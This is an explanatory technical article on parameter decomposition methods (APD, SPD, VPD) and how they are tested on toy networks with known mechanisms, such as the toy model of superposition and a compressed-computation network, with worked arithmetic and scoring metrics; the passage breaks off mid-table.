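# Testing parameter decomposition on toy networks with known mechanisms

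## What parameter decomposition does and where a known answer can come from

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that split a trained neural network's weights, the fixed numbers that training has set, into parts that should each do one job. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a network, which algorithm the network runs. Most researchers in that branch instead study activations, the intermediate values that a network computes while it processes an input.

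*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), developed at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced APD with SPD, which takes less compute and is more stable. The third method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), dates from May 2026. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used it to decompose a small language model at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Largely the same people developed all three methods and designed several of the networks on which they tested them.

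Parameter decomposition methods are hard to test on large networks because nobody knows the networks' true parts. Researchers therefore use toy models, which are small networks whose parts they think they know. The network being decomposed is called the target model, and a part of its weights that the testers believe is a correct component is called a ground-truth mechanism. How much a test proves depends a good deal on how the testers identified these mechanisms.

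### Weights, rank and superposition

A layer of a network multiplies a list of input numbers by a weight matrix, which is a table of numbers. For instance, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) turns the input (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, x₁ + 3x₂). Its entries can be written in a line as (2, 0, 1, 3). Writing out every matrix in the network this way and joining the results gives the parameter vector, a long list with one entry for each weight. A parameter component is another list of the same length, and the components of a decomposition add up to the parameter vector. Because a component has an entry for every weight, it can span multiple neurons and layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The neurons involved may be scattered over several layers, but a single vector in parameter space implements the fact.

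The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) has rank one, because its output is always (x₁ + 2x₂) times (1, 3). A rank-one matrix is the outer product of two vectors, here u = (1, 3) and v = (1, 2), which means the entry in row i and column j is uᵢ times vⱼ. Its output is the dot product of the input with v, multiplied by u.

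Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in many ways. The 2×2 identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, splits into a piece that copies x₁ and a piece that copies x₂. It also splits into a piece that sends the average of x₁ and x₂ to both outputs and a piece that adds back each input's difference from that average. Arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer either split.

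A network needs a nonlinear step between its matrices. In most of the toy models this step is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Each neuron in these networks applies the ReLU to one number. When that number is negative, the neuron outputs zero, and the weights that multiply its output have no effect. Different inputs therefore use different weights, and parameter decomposition relies on this.

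Superposition means storing more features (properties of the input) than a layer has dimensions, as overlapping directions. For example, a two-dimensional layer can store three features as directions 120 degrees apart. If only feature one is present, at strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. A ReLU sets these unwanted negative readings, called interference, to zero. But if features one and two are both present at strength 1, reading along the first direction gives only 0.5. The scheme works as long as few features are present at once.

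Standard tools for splitting a matrix also fail under superposition. Singular value decomposition, the usual way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, gives at most as many pieces as the rank of the matrix. In the example, the rank is two but there are three features.

### What a decomposition has to satisfy

In these papers, a set of components should meet four conditions. The components must add up to the weights of the target model. The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Each should be simple, which in practice means low rank and few layers. On a given input, ablating any combination of the components that the network does not need (scaling them down, partly or all the way to zero) should leave the output unchanged.

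Each demand rules out some unhelpful decompositions. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network adds up to the weights and is perfectly accurate, but Braun and colleagues reject it because it is needlessly long and its components mix unrelated functions. Without the demand for simplicity, the whole target model could count as one component, and nothing would need to be decomposed.

The fourth demand is the least obvious. Suppose that on some input, component A pushes an output up by 5 and component B pushes it down by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed all the supposedly idle components together would count them as unneeded. But removing either one alone shifts the output by 5, so Bushnaq and colleagues, in the VPD paper, would count both as needed on that input. Braun and colleagues had already used the same condition as their strict definition of an inactive component,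 although APD only estimates whether it holds.

Braun and colleagues decide how finely to divide a network using the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest. For each input, they count the bits needed to list the active components. Each one takes log₂C bits to identify it among the C components, plus α bits for each rank it has. Suppose C is 1,024 and α is 8. Two rank-one pieces that are always active together take 2 × 10 + 2 × 8 = 36 bits as separate components and 10 + 2 × 8 = 26 bits as one rank-two component, so they should be merged. If they are never active together, describing an input that needs one of them takes 18 bits when they are separate and 26 when they are merged, so they should stay separate. If they are sometimes active together, the better choice depends on α. At α = 0 everything merges into a single component,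 and as α grows without limit every component shrinks to rank one. The researcher therefore partly chooses how fine the decomposition is, which matters later when two methods disagree about how many parts a toy network has.

### Attribution-based decomposition

All three methods train the components by gradient descent on a loss, a number that measures how far the components fall short of the demands. APD gives every component a full set of weights and repeats the following steps.

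1. It compares the sum of the components with the weights of the target model. The mean squared difference is the faithfulness loss.
2. It estimates how much each component matters on the current input. An exact answer would take one run of the network for every combination of ablations, so APD uses gradients, the rates at which each output changes as each weight changes. It multiplies each rate by the component's entry for that weight and adds up the products, which approximates the effect of removing the component on that output. The root mean square over all outputs is the component's attribution.
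3. It keeps the components with the highest attributions, sums only those, and runs the network on the sum. The distance between this output and the target model's output is the minimality loss. The researcher fixes the number k of components to keep, as an average over a batch of inputs.
4. It penalises rank. Rank jumps in whole numbers and gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so APD uses the Schatten norm, which raises each singular value (the strength of each piece in a singular value decomposition) to a power p below 1 and adds up the results. With p = 0.5, a component with one singular value of 2 costs about 1.41, and a component with two singular values of 1 costs 2. The penalty pushes strength into fewer pieces.

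The total loss is faithfulness loss + β × minimality loss + α × simplicity loss. The researcher sets the weights β and α. For some networks, Braun and colleagues also required the reduced network to match some of the target model's hidden activations, since it might otherwise reach the right outputs by a different computation.

The SPD paper aims to fix three practical weaknesses of APD. Every component takes as much memory as the whole target model. The results depend heavily on k, which nobody would know in advance for a realistic network. APD also relies on gradients, which describe only the effects of small changes and can give a poor estimate of what happens when a component is removed.

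### Stochastic decomposition

SPD uses smaller pieces, writing each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents that are each an outer product of two vectors. It allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns so that it can represent mechanisms in superposition. Since every subcomponent has rank one and sits in one matrix, SPD needs no simplicity loss. However, mechanisms that have higher rank or span several layers appear as groups of subcomponents, which somebody has to put together at the end.

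Instead of using gradients and a fixed k, SPD trains a small auxiliary network for each subcomponent. This network takes the number that the subcomponent reads from the current activations and returns a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which indicates how much of the subcomponent must be kept for the output to stay the same. SPD then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by a mask, m = g + (1 − g)r. A subcomponent with g = 1 is always kept whole. At g = 0.95 it can lose up to 5% of its strength, and at g = 0 it can lose any amount. The masked network must still reproduce the target model's output.

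Drawing new masks at every training step tests the "any combination" demand by sampling. One draw per step was enough in the experiments of Bushnaq and colleagues. The full SPD loss has four terms:

- faithfulness, as in APD;
- stochastic reconstruction, the distance between the outputs of the masked network and the target model;
- a layerwise version of the same distance, which masks one layer at a time and so gives a less noisy signal;
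- importance minimality, the sum of all the g values, each raised to a power p.

Without the last term, the auxiliary networks could return g = 1 for everything, never ablate anything, and reconstruct the output perfectly. With it, a subcomponent keeps a high g only where ablating it would make the output worse. The penalty also discourages pointless splitting. If SPD split a necessary subcomponent in two, both halves would be needed, each with g near 1, and the penalty would go up.

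APD looks for mechanisms in parameter space that add up to the target weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) contrasts APD and SPD with another method, local loss landscape decomposition, which also learns directions in parameter space but fits them to gradients on individual inputs. The toy-model tests in the following sections mostly concern APD and SPD.

### Adversarial decomposition

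Random masks can miss rare failures. Suppose a decomposition fails only when twenty particular subcomponents all drop below a tenth of their strength at once. If all twenty have g = 0, a random draw produces that combination with probability 10⁻²⁰, so training will almost certainly never sample it. VPD therefore keeps the random masks but also trains the decomposition to withstand the worst masks it can find. It finds them by gradient ascent on the reconstruction error, within the same range from g to 1.

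For each weight matrix, VPD also defines a remainder, the difference between the true matrix and the sum of the subcomponents, so that all the pieces add up exactly to the true matrix. The remainder always has a causal importance of zero, so the masks may remove it at any time, and a separate loss term keeps it small. A single larger network predicts the causal importances from the target model's activations across all layers.

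The five terms of the VPD loss are adversarial reconstruction, stochastic reconstruction, importance minimality, the size of the remainder, and a penalty on subcomponents that are active too often. For a language model, "distance between outputs" means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

### Why a low loss does not settle the matter

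Training one of these methods on a real network produces a list of components and a loss. The loss measures how well the components meet the method's stated requirements under the ablations tried during training. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction "a necessary (though not sufficient) condition" for having found the mechanisms, and give an example of how badly it can mislead.

A parameter decomposition can be a lookup table, built without examining how the target model works. For every input x in the training data, it has a component that by itself makes the network give the right output on x. That component has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. One last component equals whatever is missing from the target weights and has an importance of 0 everywhere. These components add up exactly to the target model, the network needs only one of them on each input, and the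 outputs match perfectly when the masks equal the importances.

The fourth demand excludes this table, because switching on the components invented for other inputs ruins the output. But no training run can check every combination. The VPD decomposition of the language model held up fairly well against a short adversarial search but failed badly under a longer one. A stricter test would not necessarily be better. When a network stores its mechanisms in superposition, the inactive ones still cause small amounts of interference. An adversary that can choose every mask can combine these until it breaks a decomposition that most people would accept as right. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they have no fully satisfying account of how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which ablations a researcher would realistically want to perform. That is sensible advice for someone who wants to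 edit a model, but it gives no threshold for deciding that the true parts have been found.

Parameter decomposition also assumes parameter linearity: if a network has distinct mechanisms, they combine by addition in parameter space. The existing theoretical constructions for computing in superposition satisfy this assumption, at least approximately. Braun and colleagues, who named it, say that whether large trained networks do is an empirical question. A low loss alone is weak evidence that they do, because training returns components whether or not the assumption holds.

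This is why the literature relies so heavily on toy models. When the right answer is known, a tester can compare it directly with the recovered components. Without one, developers have little guidance. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes scaling to frontier language models as an increase of several orders of magnitude "with no ground truth to guide the engineering".

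### Where the answer comes from

In the toy model of superposition, a small network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it, the known answer comes from the trained weights. An input with only one feature present uses almost exclusively one column of the weight matrix, so the candidate mechanisms are the columns, each taken as a matrix with zeros everywhere else. Braun and colleagues check that these matrices have rank one, add up to the full weight matrix, and are needed only when their feature is present. A tester can then measure how closely each recovered component matches its column in direction and length. However, the argument that picks out the columns uses the same criteria that the method optimises, so a good score shows that the optimiser reaches the answer those criteria imply, but doesn't independently support the criteria.

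In other cases, researchers assume the answer from the task. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 separate functions and expected one component per function. That is a natural expectation, but nothing in the training forces the weights to divide the way the task does. This became a problem with the network's output matrix, where it was unclear whether to expect one mechanism per function or a single large one. The SPD paper adopted the second reading, against the earlier APD analysis, largely because SPD found it. Once the expected answer came largely from SPD itself, the network could no longer be used to test the method.

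A third way to get a known answer is to build it into the network. A researcher writes the weights by hand or compiles them from a program, and so knows what each weight is for. In one such network from the APD paper, four functions each have ten neurons of their own, spread over two layers. A researcher can also insert a known piece, such as an identity matrix, into a network that is otherwise trained. This approach gives the most certain knowledge of the answer, but its networks are the least representative of those people care about, because gradient descent may never produce anything like a hand-written circuit. Braun and colleagues suspected that hand-coding might explain why APD was so hard to train on their example.

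We know only fragments of the correct decomposition of a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues note in the SPD paper that the embedding matrix, which turns each word or word-piece into a vector, should have one mechanism per vocabulary entry. Nobody has a comparable expectation for most of the other matrices.

Networks that are not toys may not have ground-truth mechanisms. In a footnote to the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that one must first accept, as a matter of philosophy, that such mechanisms exist. They start from a more modest assumption, that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms, or does not use them all to the same degree, on every input. A network without that property would have no separable parts for these methods to find.

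## The toy model of superposition: an answer derived from the trained weights

The toy model of superposition has a single weight matrix, and the smaller of the two versions used to test parameter decomposition has ten weights. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, designed the model to study when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. It is the first test network in both the APD and SPD papers, and a reader can check most of what those tests show with a pocket calculator.

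### The network and its data

The network takes a list x of n numbers, compresses it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to rebuild the original list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and multiplying x by it gives the m hidden numbers. Multiplying those by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, gives n readings, one for each entry of x. The network then adds a bias (a number that doesn't depend on x) to each reading and applies the ReLU.

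Each input number stands for one feature, and the matching column of W is the direction in which the hidden layer stores that feature. The network reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the hidden numbers with the same column. A feature therefore contributes its strength times the squared length of its column to its own reading. Interference between two features comes from the dot product of their columns.

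Elhage and colleagues generated the data themselves. Each feature was absent with a fixed probability, and otherwise its strength was a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared difference between input and output. In one experiment they gave the network five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

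Without the ReLU, the network never represents more features than it has hidden dimensions, because interference would raise the loss by as much as the extra features lower it. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias pushes small positive interference below zero so that the ReLU removes it too.

The decomposition tests use two versions of the toy model, one with 5 features and 2 hidden dimensions and the other with 40 features and 10 hidden dimensions. In both, each feature is present with probability 0.05. About 77% of the inputs to the smaller network are therefore empty, 20% contain exactly one feature and 2% contain two or more. Inputs to the larger network contain two features on average, and about 60% contain at least two.

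Training does not always produce a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues found networks with two hidden dimensions much harder to train than networks with three, and they trained each one several times and kept the best. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, trained many networks with six features and two hidden dimensions. The loss often stayed level for a long time while four of the columns formed a square, then dropped suddenly as a fifth joined them to make a pentagon. Some runs finished on a square. A network like that doesn't store the remaining features, so a tester who assumed one mechanism per input feature without first looking at the trained weights would be looking for mechanisms that don't exist.

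### Why the columns are the mechanisms

Suppose a trained network does store every feature. The candidate mechanisms are then the single columns of W, and Braun and colleagues write Z⁽ᶜ⁾ for the matrix that keeps column c and is zero everywhere else. In the pentagon, with the first column pointing to the right, W is approximately

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
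| Hidden number 1 | 1.203 | 0.372 | −0.973 | −0.973 | 0.372 |
| Hidden number 2 | 0 | 1.144 | 0.707 | −0.707 | −1.144 |

Z⁽²⁾ keeps column 2 of W, with entries 0.372 and 1.144, and replaces the other eight entries with zeros. It is the outer product of column 2 with (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), so it has rank one. The five matrices add up to W. When feature 2 is absent, its input is zero, so column 2 contributes nothing to the hidden layer. The network still uses column 2 in the second step, where Wᵀ produces a reading for feature 2. The argument holds only if that reading is at or below zero after the network adds the bias, and this is the only part of the argument that depends on the trained numbers.

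Strictly speaking, the mechanism for feature 2 also includes the second bias. Braun and colleagues treat all the biases as one extra component that is always active, and the SPD tests do the same.

### Working through the pentagon

Take five columns 72 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 1.447, and set every bias to −0.447. These values make the arithmetic come out exactly when one feature is present at strength 1. The readings for feature 1 alone are:

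| Feature read | Angle from column 1 | Dot product with column 1 | After the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.447 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |

The full network outputs (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Replacing W with Z⁽¹⁾ in both places where the network uses it gives the same output. Feature 1 still gives 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. The other readings are zero before the bias and −0.447 after it, so the ReLU sets them to zero.

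Scaling the other columns makes no difference either. If column 2 shrinks to a fraction s of its length, the reading for feature 2 is 0.447s − 0.447, which is never above zero for s between 0 and 1. The same holds for column 5, and the readings for features 3 and 4 are negative at any scale. So on this input the four idle columns meet the strict requirement that a tester can ablate them in any combination. Column 1 fails it, since shrinking the column to 0.9 of its length lowers the output for feature 1 from 1 to 0.81 × 1.447 − 0.447 = 0.725. The drop is this large because the network uses the column twice and the bias stays the same.

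The column argument still holds when two neighbouring features are present. If features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, each reading is 1.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 1.447. The correct value is 1, so this is a poor reconstruction. But a decomposition only has to match the network, including its errors, and columns 1 and 2 alone give the same output as the full network.

Features 1 and 3 are different because they are not neighbours, and feature 2 lies between them. With both present at strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, and the reading for feature 3 is the same. The ReLU sets both to zero, so the network outputs nothing for the two features that are present. Feature 2 gets 0.447 from each of them, which leaves 0.447 after the bias, so the full network outputs (0, 0.447, 0, 0, 0). Columns 1 and 3 alone give all zeros, so we also have to keep column 2 to reproduce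 the full network's output, although feature 2 is absent.

By the strict test, column 2 is causally important on this input, so the "true" mechanisms are correct only up to interference. This failure is rare in the smaller test network, occurring on about one input in 190, because it requires two features that are not neighbours and whose strengths add up to more than 1.

The numbers above are an idealisation. With a bias of −0.447, the network outputs zero for any feature value below 0.309, and training finds a better compromise. Chen and colleagues worked out the regular pentagon at which the loss is stationary when every input contains exactly one feature. Its columns have length 1.170 (squared length 1.370), and its biases are −0.282. By their loss formula, its error is 0.016, about half the idealised pentagon's 0.032.

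The better pentagon achieves this by letting some interference through. When feature 1 is present at strength 1, its neighbours each receive 1.370 × 0.309 − 0.282 = 0.141, whereas column 1 alone gives them zero. This interference appears once the feature's strength passes 0.667, so the full network and column 1 disagree slightly on a third of the inputs with one feature. The values would shift somewhat in the actual test networks, where several features are sometimes present at once. But interference is probably common in a trained pentagon, so a decomposition method needs some way to settle how much of it to explain. SPD, for instance, can treat the neighbouring columns as important on strong inputs, or leave them out and accept a small error. Which option gives the lower loss depends on how heavily the researcher weights the importance penalty.

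According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has used a network with known interference to test whether parameter decomposition separates a network's logic from interference. The toy model could supply such a test, because its interference follows from the columns, but the published scores compare only the columns.

### Scoring the match

Both papers score a decomposition by asking, for each column of W, which component comes closest to it. Let wⱼ be column j of W, and let pᶜⱼ be column j of component c. The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is

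MMCS = (1/n) Σⱼ max over c of [ pᶜⱼ · wⱼ / (‖pᶜⱼ‖ ‖wⱼ‖) ]

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two columns. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula takes the best component for each feature and averages over the n features.

Cosine ignores length, so a second score covers it. Let qⱼ be column j of the component that won the comparison for feature j. The mean L2 ratio (ML2R) is

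ML2R = (1/n) Σⱼ ‖qⱼ‖ / ‖wⱼ‖

If a method split a column into two equal halves and gave them to different components, MMCS would still be 1 but ML2R would be 0.5.

Neither score penalises a component for containing too much. A method that returned the whole of W as a single component would score 1 on both, because every column would match perfectly, even though it had decomposed nothing. SPD cannot return that answer in these networks, because each of its subcomponents has rank one. APD can, so its scores have to be read together with plots of the components. For the pentagon, the plots in the APD paper show one column in each component, which the scores alone would not establish. ML2R is also an average, so one column that is too long can offset another that is too short.

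### What the two methods recovered

| Network | Method | MMCS | ML2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods find the directions. APD's cosines correspond to angles of roughly four and five degrees, and SPD's equal 1.000 to three decimal places. The lengths differ more. APD's components are 11% too short in the smaller network and 6.5% too short in the larger one, which the papers call shrinkage. Shrinkage of this size is not negligible, since shortening a column by 10% in the idealised pentagon reduced the output from 1 to 0.725 when that column acted alone.

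The cause seems to be APD's simplicity loss, the penalty on singular values. A component that contains one column has one singular value, equal to the column's length, so making the column shorter lowers the loss. The components must still add up to W, so the missing piece has to go into other components.

The pentagon shows why moving part of a column to another component can lower the penalty. In the run on the smaller network, Braun and colleagues set the power in this penalty to 1, which makes it the sum of the singular values. Suppose each component gives up 10% of its own column and takes over 10% of a column 144 degrees away. The five components still add up to W, but the sum of the singular values in each component falls from 1 to about 0.96 of a column's length. The two directions are partly aligned (apart from sign), so the added piece raises the sum by less than shortening the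 component's own column lowers it. The reconstruction error counteracts this, and the result is a compromise with columns that are somewhat too short.

Braun and colleagues only speculate about the cause. They point to a trade-off between the simplicity loss and output reconstruction, and suspect that interference makes it worse by encouraging each component to absorb small amounts of other columns. This could happen, for example, when neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both present but APD keeps only component 1. The target network's reading for feature 1 then includes a contribution from feature 2, and component 1 can reproduce some of that contribution only by containing a piece of column 2.

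SPD has no simplicity loss, and its importance penalty doesn't depend on the size of a subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues say this is why SPD's columns are nearly the right length. In the larger network the columns are 1% too long, and the scores don't show what the extra length consists of.

Braun and colleagues also describe training APD on the pentagon, the two-dimensional version, as very brittle. They got their result only after they computed the attributions from the sum of the components rather than from the target network, a change that did not help on their other networks. They used different settings for the two versions. For example, the weight on the simplicity loss was 0.7 for the smaller network and 20 for the larger one. APD kept an average of 0.211 components per input on the smaller network, where an average of 0.25 features were present, and 1 on the larger one, where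 an average of 2 were present. Braun and colleagues say that many such differences between their experiments did not come from careful comparisons, and they expect similar results from more uniform settings.

They attribute the greater difficulty of decomposing the smaller network to the amount of interference in two dimensions, and the geometry supports this. The smaller network's five features form a pentagon, and the cosines between its columns are 0.31 and −0.81, with a root mean square of 0.61. Forty directions in ten dimensions, as in the larger network, can be arranged so that the root mean square is only 0.28. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the learned weights in such models sometimes resemble an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair of directions overlaps equally and as little as possible. The larger network has four features per dimension,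 compared with two and a half in the smaller one, yet any two of its features probably interfere less.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD gave consistent results across random seeds and needed less tuning. In the smaller network, they gave it 20 subcomponents, four times as many as it needed. Five learned one column each, and the other fifteen shrank to almost nothing.

### Why standard factorisations stop at two parts

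The answer has five parts, although the matrix has rank two. Braun and colleagues point out that singular value decomposition cannot return the five columns, because it gives only two pieces for this matrix.

The pentagon makes the problem worse because its two singular values are equal (1.902 in the idealised version). The singular value decomposition is therefore not unique, and any two perpendicular directions in the hidden layer are valid. One choice splits W into its two rows. If we keep only the top row, features 2 and 5 both become 0.372, and the network can no longer distinguish them. Neither row alone corresponds to anything the network does for one feature.

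Braun and colleagues say the same limit applies to non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes a matrix as a sum of pieces with no negative entries. Such pieces also can't add up to W, because its columns form a pentagon around the origin, so it has negative entries however we rotate it.

Parameter decomposition can return five parts because it also uses the data, in which the features are present at different times. If all five features were always present together, the network would need every column on every input, and there would be no reason to treat the columns as five separate mechanisms.

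This test is easy in one respect, because the columns of W don't overlap in the weights, although their five directions share a two-dimensional hidden layer. Each column occupies its own two entries of W, so the five true components are orthogonal in parameter space. Someone who knew that each input number was a separate feature could split W into columns by hand. The methods aren't given that information and must find the split from the losses, so this is still a real test of the optimisation. It is less informative about networks in which several mechanisms share the same weights.

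### An identity matrix in the middle

Bushnaq and colleagues added a harder version. They inserted an identity matrix I between the two uses of W:

output = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

The identity matrix I passes the hidden numbers on unchanged, so the network computes the same function as before. But it now contains a second matrix, which a decomposition method also has to account for.

This tests for feature splitting, a known problem with methods that break activations into sparse features. The more features a researcher allows, the finer the pieces become. The problem is easiest to see when a layer merely copies its input, because a method that describes the layer's output as a sum of sparse features will keep dividing the copying into narrower cases as it is given more features. Braun and colleagues had claimed that parameter decomposition would not do this, because its pieces have to add up to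 the actual weights.

We can see why in the pentagon. Suppose a method splits the identity matrix I into five pieces, one per feature, each copying only the part of the hidden layer along its feature's column. At full strength the pieces add up to 2.5I, so each must be scaled by 0.4. When only feature 1 is present, its piece then passes on 0.4 of the signal, and the output falls from 1 to 0.13 unless the other pieces are used too. Splitting I by feature therefore doesn't reduce the number of pieces needed. Two pieces are enough, and both are needed whenever the network stores any feature.

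The expected answer is therefore 5 + 2 = 7 subcomponents for the smaller network and 40 + 10 = 50 for the larger one. The identity matrix counts as a single mechanism, but SPD needs at least 2 rank-one pieces to represent it in the smaller network and at least 10 in the larger one.

SPD found exactly these numbers. In the smaller network, five subcomponents of W each matched one column, two subcomponents of I added up to the identity matrix, and the rest were negligible. For W, the MMCS was 1.000 in both networks, and the ML2R was 0.992 in the smaller network and 1.031 in the larger. These scores don't cover the identity matrix, whose pieces have no correct directions to compare against because any two perpendicular directions give an equally valid split of a 2×2 identity matrix. The evidence for the identity matrix is the number of pieces and the fact that they add up to I. Someone also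 has to group the pieces to count them as one mechanism, which was easy here because Bushnaq and colleagues already knew the answer.

The result supports the claim about feature splitting in the simplest case, where a layer only copies. SPD had spare subcomponents but did not use them to split the copying into smaller parts. A matrix that does something different for each feature could be harder to judge, because a tester may not know in advance whether it should count as one mechanism or many.

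APD failed on this network, which Bushnaq and colleagues describe as unmanageably difficult to decompose with APD. They don't trace the failure to a single cause, but the identity matrix plausibly makes k harder to choose. APD has to activate the identity component on nearly every input that contains a feature, along with the columns for those features. In the smaller network, this raises the average number of components needed per input from about 0.25 to about 0.48. The identity component also has rank two, while the others have rank one, and the simplicity loss penalizes the second rank whenever the component is active.

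## Compressed computation: an answer assumed from the task

A network can store more features than a layer has dimensions, and it might similarly compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons if several functions share each neuron. Researchers call this computation in superposition when it works because few inputs are active at once. Braun and colleagues built a small network to test parameter decomposition on shared neurons. They suspected that the network's solution depends less on sparse inputs than that term implies, but their experiments on this were inconclusive, so they named the task compressed computation instead.

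### The network and its task

The network takes 100 numbers and should return x + ReLU(x) for each, which doubles positive numbers and leaves negative ones unchanged. Each input number is zero 99% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. On average, one number per input is nonzero. About 37% of inputs are all zeros, and another 37% have exactly one nonzero number.

The computation has four steps.

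1. A fixed embedding matrix W_E turns the 100 numbers into a vector with 1000 entries. Every input has its own random direction of length 1, and the vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its input.
2. The input matrix W_in reads this vector and gives one number to each of 50 neurons, which apply the ReLU.
3. The output matrix W_out turns the neurons' outputs into a second vector with 1000 entries, and the network adds it to the first. Because the first vector skips the neurons and joins the sum, this design is called a residual MLP.
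4. The unembedding matrix W_U, which is W_E with its rows and columns swapped, reads output i as the dot product of the sum with direction i.

In one line,

output = W_U W_E x + W_U W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x)

The first term already returns x with a little noise, because two random directions in 1000 dimensions overlap by only about 0.03. So the neurons only have to add ReLU(x) for each input.

The methods decompose W_in and W_out, which have 50,000 weights each. The random embedding makes this harder because the inputs no longer line up with single columns of W_in. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, call this the more realistic setting for the methods that the network was meant to test. Braun and colleagues kept the embedding fixed to simplify training. They chose 1000 dimensions because the trained network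 then did better than a simple baseline. Narrower embeddings cause more interference and worse performance.

### The naive solution

A single neuron can compute ReLU(x) for one input almost perfectly by reading from that input's direction and writing back along it. With 50 neurons, a network can do this for 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. For the ignored inputs it returns x instead of x + ReLU(x), which is correct when x is negative and too low by x when x is positive. This naive solution is the baseline. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) report that its loss is 0.0833 per feature when the embedding adds no noise, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*.

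The trained network has a lower loss than the naive solution. The naive solution makes no errors on half of the functions, so a network can only beat it by reducing the error on the other half. Braun and colleagues took the lower loss as a sign that the network computes all 100 functions.

The network's behaviour seemed to fit this answer. It treats all 100 inputs about equally. When one input is 1 and the rest are zero, the matching output is about 1.6 instead of the correct 2, so the neurons supply about 0.6 of the 1 that they should. The squared error on that output is 0.16. The naive solution has an error of 0 for half of the inputs and 1 for the other half, or 0.5 on average. A network that falls short on every function can therefore still have a lower total error than the naive solution, provided its errors on the other 99 outputs are small enough. Braun and colleagues think the shortfall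 comes from the squared-error loss. Larger weights in W_out would bring the matching output closer to 2 but would also increase the errors on the other outputs.

However, a lower loss shows only that the network doesn't use the naive solution. Bhagat and colleagues later traced the lower loss to small overlaps in the embedding, which they write as a mixing matrix. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* says that a comparison with a baseline loss needs a separate check of the mechanism.

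### One component per function

The expected answer, one parameter component for each of the 100 functions, came from the task and not from the trained weights. In a post announcing the paper, Apollo Research still described the correct decomposition as "known" for this network and the other toy models.

For the input matrix, the weights themselves support the assumption. The 100 directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. We can therefore split W_in into 100 rank-one pieces that each respond to only one input. Any remaining part of W_in responds to none of the inputs and has no effect. When an input is zero, its piece sends nothing to the neurons, so we can remove it without changing anything. This is the column argument from the toy model of superposition, but it is simpler here because the network uses W_in only once. The argument holds whatever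 the neurons compute.

The argument does not extend to the output matrix. W_out receives the outputs of 50 neurons, and 100 patterns of neuron activity cannot all be linearly independent in 50 dimensions.

### Neuron contributions

Both papers check a decomposition by looking at which neurons serve each function. For function i, they multiply two numbers for every neuron: the strength with which the neuron reads input i and the strength with which it writes to output i. Braun and colleagues call the product the neuron's contribution:

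contributions(i) = (W_U[i,:] W_out) ⊙ (W_in W_E[:,i])

W_U[i,:] is row i of the unembedding matrix, W_E[:,i] is the direction of input i, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The result is a list of 50 numbers for each function.

Consider a miniature network with three functions and two neurons, A and B, and no noise from the embedding.

| Function | A reads | B reads | A writes | B writes | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
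|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

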